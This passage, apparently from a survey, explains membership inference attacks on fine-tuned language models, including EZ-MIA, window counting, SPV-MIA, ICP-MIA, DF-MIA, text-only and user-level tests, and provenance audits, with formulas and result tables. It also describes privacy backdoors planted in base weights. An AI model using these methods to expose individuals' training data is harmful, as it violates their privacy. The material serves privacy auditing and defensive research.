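Error positions matter most because the training gradient pushes hardest on tokens that the model predicts badly.

For example, suppose a member has four error positions with differences of +1.2, +0.8, +0.5 and −0.5. Its upward sum is 2.5 and its downward sum is 0.5, so its score is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5. A non-member with differences of +0.3, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 has an upward sum of 0.5 and a downward sum of 1.0, so its score is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. Any threshold between 0.5 and 5 separates the two.

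A simple average would also separate them, since the member averages 0.5 and the non-member −0.125. But a second non-member, full of rare words whose probabilities vary widely, might have differences of +3.0, +2.0, −1.0 and −1.5. Its average of 0.625 is higher than the member's, while its EZ score of 5.0/2.5 = 2 is well below the member's 5. Multiplying all of a record's differences by the same positive number leaves *P*/*N* unchanged, so records with volatile tokens don't automatically score higher.

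EZ-MIA requires one pass through each model and no training. SPV-MIA, an earlier attack by Fu and colleagues, requires about 42 passes and a custom reference model. Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA on three datasets, each with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members of exactly 128 tokens. The datasets included AG News (short news items) and XSum (news articles). They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 but used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, so comparing the rows for the two models doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

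| Dataset and model | Loss: AUC | Loss: TPR at 1% FPR | Plain ratio: AUC | Plain ratio: TPR at 1% FPR | EZ-MIA: AUC | EZ-MIA: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 0.725 | 4.1% | 0.810 | 5.2% | 0.984 | 66.3% |
| AG News, GPT-2 | 0.742 | 2.0% | 0.773 | 2.0% | 0.950 | 39.4% |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 0.742 | 5.5% | 0.961 | 14.7% | 0.993 | 82.6% |
| WikiText, Llama-2 | 0.553 | 1.7% | 0.623 | 2.5% | 0.771 | 9.4% |
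| AG News, Llama-2 | 0.691 | 1.6% | 0.844 | 3.8% | 0.961 | 46.7% |
| XSum, Llama-2 | 0.579 | 1.9% | 0.799 | 5.5% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

On XSum with GPT-2, the plain ratio had an AUC only 0.03 lower than EZ-MIA's but found less than a fifth as many members at 1% FPR. A few volatile non-members at the top of the plain ratio's ranking could explain this. At 0.1% FPR, EZ-MIA still found 33.1% of members on XSum, 14.0% on WikiText and 9.8% on AG News.

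The choice of tokens matters more than the exact form of the score. In a smaller trial on XSum with GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), *P*/*N* had an AUC of 0.895 at error positions and 0.797 at positions where the model's top prediction was right. Other ways of combining the differences at error positions had similar AUCs: 0.904 for the share of positive differences, 0.899 for the median, 0.898 for *P* − *N* and 0.877 for the mean. The top scores are too close to rank on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, but counting how often the probability rose worked at least as well as *P*/*N*.

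Other attacks also focus on difficult tokens. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compares the target and reference models only on the tokens to which the target gives the lowest probabilities. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models and limits how much any one token can contribute. Its attack had a mean AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA across six kinds of text, compared with 0.819 for an earlier attack.

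### Where the Error Zone attack fails

The main EZ-MIA experiments used texts of equal length, unlike real emails and medical notes. When Ilić and colleagues let lengths vary on XSum, the members that the attack missed at 10% FPR averaged 430 tokens, compared with 354 for all members. Fine-tuning had made these missed members harder to predict, perhaps because they differed from the rest of the fine-tuning set.

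The wrongly flagged non-members averaged 94 tokens and 46 error positions, compared with 363 and 189 for all non-members. The base model had predicted them unusually badly, so fine-tuning improved the predictions a lot. *P*/*N* is also unstable when a record has few error positions, because one or two tokens can change it sharply. An auditor could reduce the problem by setting separate thresholds for short and long records.

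The attack also did much worse on email. On the Enron emails, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.886 against an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but found only 3.3% of members at 1% FPR, barely more than the plain ratio's 2.7%. On PubMed medical abstracts with the same model, EZ-MIA found 46.4% and the plain ratio 28.8%. The reason may be that emails quote each other. A held-out email that contains part of a training email would look like a member, and a few such emails would be enough to raise the threshold for 1% FPR.

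Even the headline result on WikiText may be fragile. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 at half the earlier learning rate. At 1% FPR, it found 40.8% of members on AG News and 86.8% on XSum, close to the first results. On WikiText, the AUC was still 0.971, but the TPR fell from 66.3% to 5.8%. The lower learning rate can't easily explain a drop on only one dataset. The second test set had only about 500 non-members, so the five with the highest scores determined the threshold. A non-member with a very small downward sum gets a very large *P*/*N*, and a few of these could have raised the threshold enough to cause the drop in TPR.

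### Counting short windows

Chen and colleagues examined 10 million token differences from their Pythia model to find the membership signal. The largest improvements were almost equally common in members and non-members, because they came from words typical of the domain. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that the target model predicted worse than the base model did. When fine-tuning makes the domain's common words more probable, other words must become less probable. Training on a record partly offsets this for the record's own words, so members had fewer large drops in probability. This is consistent with the downward sum being useful in EZ-MIA.

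About 1.8% of the token differences in members were more than three standard deviations from the mean, against 0.3% in a normal distribution. One such token can dominate an average. The window-based comparison (WBC) limits its influence by counting short stretches of text instead of averaging over the whole:

1. Compute the difference between the two models for every token, this time without leaving any out.
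2. Slide a window of *w* tokens along the text and add up the differences inside it.
3. Find the share of windows with a sum above zero.
4. Repeat for ten window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens, and average the shares.

The numbers from the EZ-MIA example can serve as the values for four consecutive tokens, with window sizes of 2 and 3. For the member, the two-token sums are 2.0, 1.3 and 0, with two of the three above zero. The three-token sums are 2.5 and 0.8, both above zero. The score is the average of 2/3 and 1, or 0.83. For the non-member, the two-token sums are 0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, and the three-token sums are 0.1 and −0.8. The shares above zero are 1/3 and 1/2, so the score is 0.42.

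If the non-member's first token were a common domain word with a difference of +5.0 instead of +0.3, the average difference would rise to 1.05, about twice the member's 0.5. The EZ score would rise to 5.2, just above the member's 5, if the token were still at an error position. The WBC score would stay at 0.42 because the same windows would still be above zero.

On the Khan Academy-style texts, WBC had an AUC of 0.837 and found 14.6% of members at 1% FPR, while the plain ratio had an AUC of 0.692 and found 4.5%. When Chen and colleagues averaged the window sums instead of counting the positive ones, the AUC fell to 0.705, and without the base model it fell to 0.569. The best single window size was four tokens, with an AUC of 0.834. At 32 tokens the AUC was 0.702, because more of the windows contained an extreme token.

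Short windows probably work well because adding a few neighbouring tokens reduces ordinary noise, and counting signs then limits the effect of outliers. Memorized phrases are a less likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the extreme differences were scattered almost at random through the text. The method needs long texts to work. When the researchers cut the same texts from 512 tokens to 64, the AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.606 and the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 13.5% to 1.9%.

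It isn't clear whether WBC or EZ-MIA is stronger, because neither paper compares its attack with the other. Their results on GPT-2 models also differ. In Chen and colleagues' tests, WBC had an AUC of 0.505 on Khan Academy-style texts, which they attribute to small models memorizing little of complex data. Size alone can't be the reason, since EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.902 on medical abstracts with an even smaller model, the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT2. The datasets, training and attacks all differed, so a fair comparison would have to run both attacks on the same fine-tuned models.

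### Adding the base model to older attacks

Older attacks on language models use only the target model, and many of them have no good way to correct for difficulty. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, showed that the base model can improve almost any of them. If *S* is an attack's score, with higher values indicating membership, the calibrated score is the change caused by fine-tuning:

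$$S_{\text{cal}}(x) = S(x;\ \text{target}) - S(x;\ \text{base})$$

If *S* is the negative of the loss, the calibrated score is the plain ratio. Ran and colleagues extended the idea to five other attacks. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens in the text, on the assumption that a model rarely assigns very low probabilities to tokens in its training data. Min-K%++ first adjusts each log-probability for the mean and spread of the model's log-probabilities at that position. The neighbourhood attack checks whether the model's loss is lower on the exact record than on versions with a few words replaced. MoPe adds random noise to the model's weights and measures how much the loss on the record rises. The last attack treats a small gradient with respect to the input as a sign of membership.

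Calibrating Min-K% with the base model can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a member's two least probable tokens have log-probabilities of −4.0 and −5.0 under the target model, an average of −4.5, and a non-member's have −3.5 and −4.5, an average of −4.0. The original attack ranks the non-member higher. The base model's two lowest values average −6.0 for the member and −4.5 for the non-member. Subtracting these from the target model's averages gives 1.5 for the member and 0.5 for the non-member, so the calibrated attack ranks the member higher.

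Ran and colleagues tested the attacks on Llama-2 after three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning. The datasets were AG News, Open Assistant's chatbot conversations, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each cell gives the AUC before and after calibration.

| Attack | AG News | Open Assistant | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |
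| Min-K% | 0.664 → 0.731 | 0.550 → 0.595 | 0.635 → 0.674 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |
| MoPe | 0.635 → 0.731 | 0.508 → 0.561 | 0.560 → 0.640 |
| Input gradient | 0.650 → 0.679 | 0.567 → 0.588 | 0.624 → 0.613 |

Calibration raised the AUC in 17 of 18 cases. With 512 members and 512 non-members per dataset, the smallest changes could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. Min-K%++ was the best attack on all three datasets, with and without calibration. Ran and colleagues measured success by AUC alone, so their results don't show how many members the calibrated attacks could identify with few false positives. Calibration stopped helping in some heavily overfitted models. On Open Assistant, the uncalibrated attacks overtook the calibrated ones as training went on.

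### Learning the test from other models

Researchers chose the formulas for all of these scores by hand. In their follow-up paper, Ilić and colleagues trained a classifier to find a better one. Labelled examples are easy to produce because anyone can fine-tune a public model on public text and know exactly which texts are members. The team fine-tuned ten models on each of three text collections. For every token, they recorded 154 numbers, including the losses of the fine-tuned and base models, the difference between those losses, and the ranks of the most and least probable tokens. The classifier has fewer than 500,000 parameters and uses these numbers to recognize members.

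On seven other transformer models and four other datasets, the classifier found an average of 37.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.0% for EZ-MIA and 5.6% for the plain ratio. On WikiText with GPT-2, the classifier found 63.2% and EZ-MIA found 5.8%, so EZ-MIA missed much of the evidence that the fine-tuned model leaked. However, the classifier needs more access, because its inputs include scores for tokens across the whole vocabulary, not only for the record's own tokens.

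A shadow-model attack learns how one private domain behaves, but this classifier worked on domains and models that were absent from its training. It also worked on models that aren't transformers, with an AUC of 0.963 on Mamba, which has no attention layers. The researchers shuffled the values of each group of inputs to see which mattered. Shuffling the comparisons between the target and base models lowered the AUC on transformers by 0.390, and shuffling the target model's own values lowered it by 0.259.

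### Choosing a reference model

An attacker who doesn't know the exact base model can use a similar one as the reference, but the attack works less well. Against a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Chen and colleagues found that WBC's AUC fell from 0.837 with the exact base model to 0.774 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and to 0.673 with GPT-J, which has a different architecture. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia did no better than the smaller one, with an AUC of 0.769.

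In theory, a reference model trained on the right domain should beat the base model, because it would remove the domain gain. The OLMo experiment supports this. The plain ratio's AUC was 0.603 when the reference was the checkpoint from before the training stage, and 0.745 when it was another official run that used the same data in a different order and without the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues calculated that a test of whether a whole collection went into training would need 87 matched pairs for an 80% chance of success with the earlier checkpoint, but only 14 with the other run.

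Ran and colleagues got a different result on fine-tuned models. They attacked models tuned on AG News and found that the base model was generally a better reference than a model tuned on a different collection of news. This is probably because their tuned reference was trained on a related domain, whereas the second OLMo run was trained on nearly the same data as the target. An outsider attacking a hospital's model could at best tune a reference on related data, so the base model is a sensible default.

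Every test of this kind loses power when the base model already predicts the record well, because fine-tuning then changes its prediction only slightly. On WikiText, which probably appears in Llama-2's pretraining data, even the learned classifier had an AUC of only 0.781 against that model, compared with 0.988 on XSum. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a public document was absent from the fine-tuning set.

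### Membership without recovery

A successful test gives only a lower bound on how much a model reveals about records the attacker already has in full, because a stronger attack might find more. On WikiText, the plain ratio reached 5.2% and EZ-MIA reached 66.3% against the same fine-tuned GPT-2 model, so an auditor who used only the plain ratio would have badly underestimated the leakage. EZ-MIA can score a record without any non-members, but an outsider who lacks suitable non-members can't tell what false-positive rate a threshold produces.

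As with the pretrained models that Hayes and colleagues attacked, a positive result doesn't mean that anyone could extract the record. EZ-MIA uses only the tokens where the model's top prediction is wrong. In the GPT-2-XL trial, members averaged 173 error positions in 354 tokens, and the attack still had an AUC of 0.895. If someone prompted that model with the beginning of a typical member and always took the most probable next token, the output would usually depart from the record within a few words. The average log-probability gain at members' error positions was 0.30, which would raise a surname's probability from 0.001 to 0.00135. That adds to the evidence of membership, but the model would still produce the surname only about once in 740 attempts at that position.

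## Membership tests under other kinds of access

EZ-MIA and WBC need the exact record, the target model's token log-probabilities and a reference model, ideally the base model. Many attackers lack at least one of these. A company might train on emails the attacker has never seen, offer a chatbot that returns only text, or fine-tune a proprietary model. Sometimes the attacker can compensate with extra queries, extra training or other texts by the record's author.

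### Building a reference model from the target's output

Mattern and colleagues introduced the neighbourhood attack in 2023, and it does not need a reference model. Memorizing a text raises the probability of its exact wording more than that of close variants, so a large drop in probability from the record to slightly altered copies suggests membership. The drop is a weak signal on its own. Across four models and three datasets, Fu and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.60 for this attack, which found 3.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. One likely reason is that some texts, such as standard consent forms, have a fixed wording, so changing a word makes them much less probable under any competent model.

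SPV-MIA corrects for this by measuring the same drop in a second model. The attacker still needs log-probabilities and a way to fine-tune the base model, but not a dataset that resembles the private one, because the target model's own output takes its place:

1. Prompt the target model with short pieces of public text and collect what it writes.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on this output to get a "self-prompted" reference model.
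3. Make *N* pairs of paraphrases of the record. A small language model replaces about 20% of the tokens to make one paraphrase. The other uses replacements that differ from the original words in roughly the opposite direction, judged by the numerical vectors that represent each word.
4. Measure the drop in probability from the record to its paraphrases under both models.
5. Subtract the reference model's drop from the target model's, and flag the record as a member if the result is large.

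For a model *M* that gives the text *x* the probability $p_M(x)$, the drop is

$$D_M(x) = p_M(x) - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[p_M(x_n^{+}) + p_M(x_n^{-})\big]$$

where $x_n^{+}$ and $x_n^{-}$ are the two paraphrases in a pair. The membership score is

$$\text{SPV}(x) = D_{\text{target}}(x) - D_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

The pairs help to distinguish a peak in the probability from a slope. If a paraphrase is a small step *z* away from the text, then

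$$p(x \pm z) \approx p(x) \pm g\cdot z + \tfrac{1}{2}z^{\top}Hz$$

where *g* is the slope and *H* the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over a pair cancels the slope, so the drop is about $-\tfrac{1}{2}z^{\top}Hz$, which is positive at a peak. Text isn't continuous, so this is only a rough guide, and in practice the pairing added little. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ordinary unpaired variants lowered the average AUC only from 0.930 to 0.918.

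The reference model can correct a ranking that the neighbourhood attack gets wrong. Suppose the target model gives a letter from the fine-tuning set an average log-probability of −2.0 and its paraphrases −2.7, a drop of 0.7. It gives a consent form outside the set −0.9 and the form's paraphrases −1.8, a drop of 0.9. The neighbourhood attack therefore ranks the form as more likely to be a member. SPV-MIA subtracts the drop under the reference model. If that drop is 0.4 for the letter and 0.9 for the form, their scores are 0.3 and 0, and the letter ranks higher.

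Across the four models and three datasets, SPV-MIA averaged an AUC of 0.924 and found 46.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The plain ratio to the base model averaged 0.698 and 10.5%. Most of the improvement came from the self-prompted reference. Removing it lowered the AUC on LLaMA to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the dataset, while removing the paraphrases left it between 0.88 and 0.92. This makes sense if the reference model learns the private domain from the target's output and so removes much of the domain gain.

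The attack worked about as well with a thousand queries as with ten thousand, and prompting the target with unrelated text lowered performance by at most 3.6%. The attack may miss the records that leak most, because a target that reproduces its training records will pass them on to the reference model.

### Why a rerun gave lower scores

Ilić and colleagues ran the published SPV-MIA code on their own fine-tuned models and detected far fewer members than the original paper reported. Both studies used GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

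| Dataset and model | Original: AUC | Original: TPR at 1% FPR | Rerun: AUC | Rerun: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 0.975 | 67.3% | 0.899 | 17.5% |
| WikiText, GPT-J | 0.929 | 55.4% | 0.763 | 4.9% |
| AG News, GPT-2 | 0.949 | 42.9% | 0.879 | 18.1% |
| AG News, GPT-J | 0.885 | 34.8% | 0.915 | 21.6% |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 0.944 | 42.1% | 0.927 | 31.4% |
| XSum, GPT-J | 0.897 | 38.6% | 0.761 | 5.6% |

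The two sets of target models were trained with the same learning rate and batch size, but other settings differed. Fu and colleagues trained for up to 10 epochs, with early stopping, and used LoRA throughout. Ilić and colleagues trained for three epochs, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and used LoRA for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. They also built their own test sets by joining consecutive texts and cutting them into equal pieces.

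The original models' extra epochs should make them leak more, while full fine-tuning should make the rerun's GPT-2 leak more. Both teams used LoRA on GPT-J, so the tuning method can't explain the results there, although the adapter settings may have differed. The main remaining explanations are the number of epochs and the data, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

The original GPT-J result on WikiText is also surprising because SPV-MIA found more than half of the members even though the model's perplexity was less than 1% lower on the training set (12.35) than on the test set (12.44). Memorization can leave traces that barely change the average loss, but with a gap this small it would be worth checking whether a classifier given only the texts can separate the two sets.

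The teams also disagree about whether the self-prompted reference is worth using. On XSum with LLaMA, Fu and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.919 with that reference and no paraphrases, compared with 0.759 for the plain ratio to the base model. When Ilić and colleagues ran their own EZ-MIA test on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the AUC was 0.891 with a self-prompted reference and 0.895 with the base model. In their rerun of SPV-MIA on XSum, the plain ratio had a higher AUC than SPV-MIA on all three models. A self-prompted reference may help most when the score has no other protection against domain gain, but it isn't a clear improvement for an attacker who has the base model.

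### Testing whether a record has anything left to gain

An attacker without the base model can instead estimate how much the target model would still improve on a record with more training. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, base this approach on the diminishing returns of training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for two epochs on HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers, then briefly trained it further on a mixture of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.368 on the non-members but only 0.125 on the members, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the members.

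An outsider usually can't train the target model further, so the attack, ICP-MIA, uses a hint in the prompt as a substitute. Language models can learn from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights. The attacker measures the log-probability of the answer *y* to a question *x*, puts a hint *C* in front of the question, and measures it again. With *K* different hints, the score is

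$$\text{ICP}(x,y) = \min_{1\le j\le K}\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y\mid C_j,x)\big]$$

The minimum corresponds to the hint that helps most. A score near zero suggests a member, and a strongly negative score suggests a non-member. The hint can be a similar question and answer from a public dataset, the record itself with part of the answer masked, or the record with a different answer written by another language model. Masking worked best when it removed roughly 30% to 70% of the answer. With less masking, the hint revealed the answer for members and non-members alike, and with much more, it didn't help for either.

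The improvement from hints only partly tracks the improvement from an actual training step. In one test, the rank correlation between them was 0.547. Easy non-members can also still be mistaken for members. Suppose the best hint raises a member's answer from −40 to −37 and a non-member's from −70 to −52, for scores of −3 and −18. A short, standard answer outside the training set might rise only from −6 to −4. Its score of −2 would make it look like a member, because it had little room to improve.

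Even so, ICP-MIA often did better than methods that had the base model. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 after two epochs of full fine-tuning. MedInstruct contains medical instructions with responses, and CNN-DM contains news articles with summaries. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR. ICP-MIA used hints made from the record being tested.

| Attack | HealthCareMagic | MedInstruct | CNN-DM |
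|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.770, 4.2% | 0.907, 26.6% | 0.929, 8.8% |
| Plain ratio | 0.796, 1.8% | 0.885, 7.8% | 0.925, 35.4% |
| SPV-MIA | 0.781, 3.4% | 0.946, 48.6% | 0.974, 60.2% |
| ICP-MIA | 0.942, 17.2% | 0.959, 32.6% | 0.965, 51.8% |

A classifier given only word counts performed close to chance on all three datasets, so differences in vocabulary can't explain these scores. For the SPV-MIA row, Lu and colleagues trained the reference model on held-out records from the private dataset instead of the target's output, so it isn't a straightforward rerun of the attack. Despite that advantage, the attack found only 3.4% of members on HealthCareMagic.

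ICP-MIA depends on the target's ability to learn from its prompt. On CNN-DM with the older Pythia model, which has no instruction tuning, the attack found 14.4% of members, while the plain ratio found 19.1%. Without a base model for comparison, the attack could also mistake pretraining data for fine-tuning data. To check, the researchers gradually replaced the non-members with text from Pythia's pretraining data. The attack became only slightly worse, which suggests that it responds mostly to recent training.

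### Training a reference on the records under test

*DF-MIA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed for an attacker who has the base model and the target model's losses, but whose only text from the private domain is a batch of candidate records. The non-members in that batch are exactly the text a reference model should be trained on.

The attacker first runs a simpler test, such as the neighbourhood attack, to estimate which candidates are non-members. The attacker then builds a new training set, giving records that are more likely to be non-members higher weights and therefore more copies. Replacing some words in the half of this set with the highest weights limits the effect of members that the first test mistook for non-members. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the base model on the set and subtracts the resulting reference model's loss from the target's. The difference is large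 for non-members, because the reference model has a low loss on them and the target a higher one, and smaller for members, because the target's loss on them is also low.

DF-MIA had AUCs between 0.810 and 0.929 across three datasets and three models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found between 5.8% and 26.9% of members, while the plain ratio found between 1.3% and 9.8%. Repeating the likely non-members was the most important step. Without it, the detection rate for GPT-Neo on AG News fell from 9.8% to 2.7%.

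Lu and colleagues object that training on the test records is a strong assumption and may bias the evaluation. It does limit where the attack applies, because someone with a single medical letter has no batch to train on. If most of the batch were members, the reference model would learn them too, and much of the difference would disappear. A record's score also depends on which other records are in the batch, so the same letter could pass the threshold in one audit and fail in another.

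### When the model returns only text

An attacker who can't see log-probabilities can estimate them from the text the model generates. PETAL, which He and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, does this one token at a time. The attacker gives the model the beginning of the record and measures how close in meaning the next word it generates is to the real one. When the real word is "physician", a model that writes "doctor" probably gave it a fairly high probability, while one that writes "invoice" probably didn't. To convert similarity into probability, the attacker fits a straight line on an open model, where both can be measured. The attacker then computes perplexity from the estimated probabilities, and a low value suggests membership.

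PETAL therefore approximates the loss attack and, like it, can mistake easy texts for training data. He et al. designed PETAL for pretraining data, on which they found that earlier text-only attacks hardly worked, though they describe those attacks as highly effective on fine-tuning data.

Lu and colleagues tested PETAL on their fine-tuned Llama model and also used PETAL's estimates in a text-only version of ICP-MIA. These are the AUCs, with the ordinary loss attack for comparison.

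| Attack | Access | HealthCareMagic | MedInstruct | CNN-DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Log-probabilities | 0.770 | 0.907 | 0.929 |
| PETAL | Text only | 0.735 | 0.776 | 0.902 |
| ICP-MIA | Log-probabilities | 0.942 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| ICP-MIA | Text only | 0.914 | 0.781 | 0.935 |

Hiding the log-probabilities lowered the attacker's score by no more than 0.035 on two of the datasets, but by 0.13 or more on MedInstruct. Returning only text therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't reliably prevent it. These results don't include the detection rate at a low false-positive rate, which is where rough probability estimates would probably weaken the attack most. The attacks also take many queries, about one for every token of the record, and work only on a model that will continue a given text. A chatbot that answers only in its own words, or that limits the number of queries, would be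 harder to attack.

### When the attacker doesn't have the record

Someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their emails may no longer have the emails it used. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2023) defines a test for this situation. The attacker has several texts by one person, which may or may not be in the fine-tuning set, and tries to determine whether the developer used any of that person's data. The test is possible because people tend to write about the same topics in the same vocabulary and style, so training on some of a person's emails also makes the model better at predicting the others.

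When the test is for a person's data, part of the domain gain becomes evidence, though it is a source of error in tests for a single record. A natural score is the plain ratio averaged over the person's texts, and averaging makes a weak signal usable. Suppose training on someone's data raises the score of each of their other emails by half a standard deviation. With one email and normally distributed scores, the AUC is about 0.64. With 16 independent emails, the noise in the average is a quarter as large and the AUC rises to about 0.92. However, averaging doesn't remove differences between people. An employee whose emails closely resemble the rest of the company's would have a high score even if the developer had left all of them out.

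Asking the model about a person takes even less information. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) give a model a name and 20 associated people, places or organizations as clues, then ask who the person is. They repeat the question with clues reordered, removed or altered, assuming that a model with real knowledge of the person will answer consistently. The AUC reached 0.97 on OpenLLaMA, a pretrained model. But the non-members were invented people, whose names each combined two real ones and whose clues came from unrelated Wikipedia pages. A real person's clues fit together, which could make the answers more consistent even if the model had never encountered that person. The result is weak evidence about fine-tuned models until someone repeats the test with real people whom the developer left out of the fine-tuning data.

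Companies face the same problem on a larger scale when they suspect a competitor of training on their dataset. The matched-pair test of Banaei and colleagues can combine weak evidence from many documents, but it needs log-probabilities and the documents themselves. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only generated text and a sample of the owner's data. The test is also meant to catch a developer who has tried to hide the source.

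The auditor begins with blank or neutral prompts, so that the questions don't steer the model towards the disputed data. Altered versions of the model's answers become the next prompts, and this continues until the auditor has about 2,000 outputs. The auditor then compares these with 2,000 of the owner's texts:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{m_r}{e^{k\gamma}}$$

Here $m_r$ measures how similar the two collections are in meaning, with more weight on texts that contain distinctive words. γ measures how much their patterns of word use differ, and *k* sets the weight of that difference. The auditor concludes that the developer used the data if the similarity exceeds 0.5 by more than sampling error could explain.

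In one trial, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on some HealthCareMagic conversations and tested it with others. The similarity was 0.615, compared with 0.432 for medical conversations written by ChatGPT. When they paraphrased the training data first, the figures were 0.564 and 0.448. When they trained on the real conversations and then transferred the knowledge to a second model using only the ChatGPT conversations, the second model still scored 0.662 and 0.439. The test also worked on GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model they had fine-tuned on 3,000 medical texts. Over all the trials and a range of well-performing thresholds, the test detected 95.6% of the cases in which the data had been used and wrongly flagged 4.4% of those in which it had not.

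The test's main weakness is its false-positive rate. The trials used only three unrelated datasets for comparison, and these were easy to tell from the owner's data. For example, the owner's court rulings came from Delaware and mention it, while the comparison rulings came from Arizona. It would be harder to rule out copying if a developer had trained on real conversations from a different online clinic with the same kinds of patients and doctors, because those conversations might well score above 0.5. The test's confidence interval accounts for the random choice of texts from each source but not for variation between sources, so a high similarity justifies further investigation but does not prove copying.

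### When the attacker supplies the base model

Most of these attacks assume that the base model has not been tampered with, but anyone can upload a model to a public repository. An attacker who controls the starting weights can prepare them so that later fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace of the data. Two papers from 2024, both titled *Privacy Backdoors*, demonstrated this. Wen and colleagues altered base models so that the final loss on chosen records depended much more on whether the developer had fine-tuned on them, which made membership inference easier. Feng and Tramèr prepared weights that stored individual training examples during fine-tuning and then resisted further change, so that an attacker with the finished model could reconstruct some of the examples. The attack in a 2025 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, needed only the fine-tuned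 model's text output and, in a realistic setting, recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning prompts word for word. Leakage measured on models with an untampered base therefore does not show how much a tampered one might leak, and a developer with private data has good reason to check where the starting weights came from.

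## Experiments that vary training passes, dataset size and learning rate

The same attack can identify most of the training examples of one fine-tuned model and almost none of another's, partly because developers train their models differently. Some researchers have varied one training setting at a time and measured how leakage changes. They found clear evidence that more epochs increase leakage and that more data slowly reduces it, but there is much less evidence on the effect of learning rate.

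### Three phases in GPT-2

In an early experiment of this kind, from 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on each of three datasets: the Enron emails, 36,718 samples from Wikipedia and 42,068 from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. After every epoch they measured the model's perplexity on held-out validation text. They also ran the plain ratio attack and recorded the share of members it found at a 10% false-positive rate. Training went through three phases:

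1. Fitting and memorization: validation perplexity falls and the attack finds more members.
2. Memorization only: validation perplexity stays almost flat, but the attack keeps finding more members.
3. Overfitting: validation perplexity starts to rise again.

The researchers set the boundaries between phases by rules of thumb, such as the point where the curve of detection against perplexity suddenly steepens, so the phases are descriptive rather than exact. The phases appeared on all three datasets, whether the team trained the whole model, only its last layer or small adapters. Two other small models, DistilGPT2 and OpenAI's original GPT, behaved similarly.

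The second phase matters most to a developer. Mireshghallah and colleagues showed that each extra epoch on this plateau adds leakage and improves the model very little, so they recommend stopping early in the plateau. Earlier work on BERT classifiers had found the same plateau but suggested that training could stop anywhere on it, since accuracy hardly changed.

### From one epoch to ten

Later experiments showed the same trend with stronger attacks and larger models. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on XSum news articles and ran the EZ-MIA attack after each of three epochs, on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack's AUC rose from 0.895 after the first epoch to 0.957 after the third. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of members it detected rose from 54.1% to 90.2%.

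The first figure is more worrying for developers, because after one epoch the model has trained on each record only once. Hayes and colleagues found that a single pass reveals much less in pretraining.

Ran and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2-XL, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 for ten epochs on news classification (AG News), chatbot conversations (Open Assistant) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Validation perplexity fell and then rose, while the best attack's AUC kept rising. After ten epochs, the AUC was close to 1.0 in some runs, especially with Llama-2.

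Ran and colleagues point out that long training also makes attacks hard to compare, because nearly all of them do well against a heavily overfitted model. They therefore based their main comparisons on three epochs of training, when validation perplexity was still fairly low. A new attack tested only after ten epochs may look stronger than it would against a carefully trained model.

### Larger datasets

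Ilić and colleagues also varied the number of training records. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with LoRA on 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 sequences from WikiText, for three epochs each. The table gives each attack's AUC, followed by the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of members and non-members, calculated from the AUC assuming normally distributed scores.

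| Training sequences | Loss | Plain ratio | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 (0.30) | 0.684 (0.68) | 0.870 (1.59) |
| 50,000 | 0.562 (0.22) | 0.629 (0.47) | 0.797 (1.18) |
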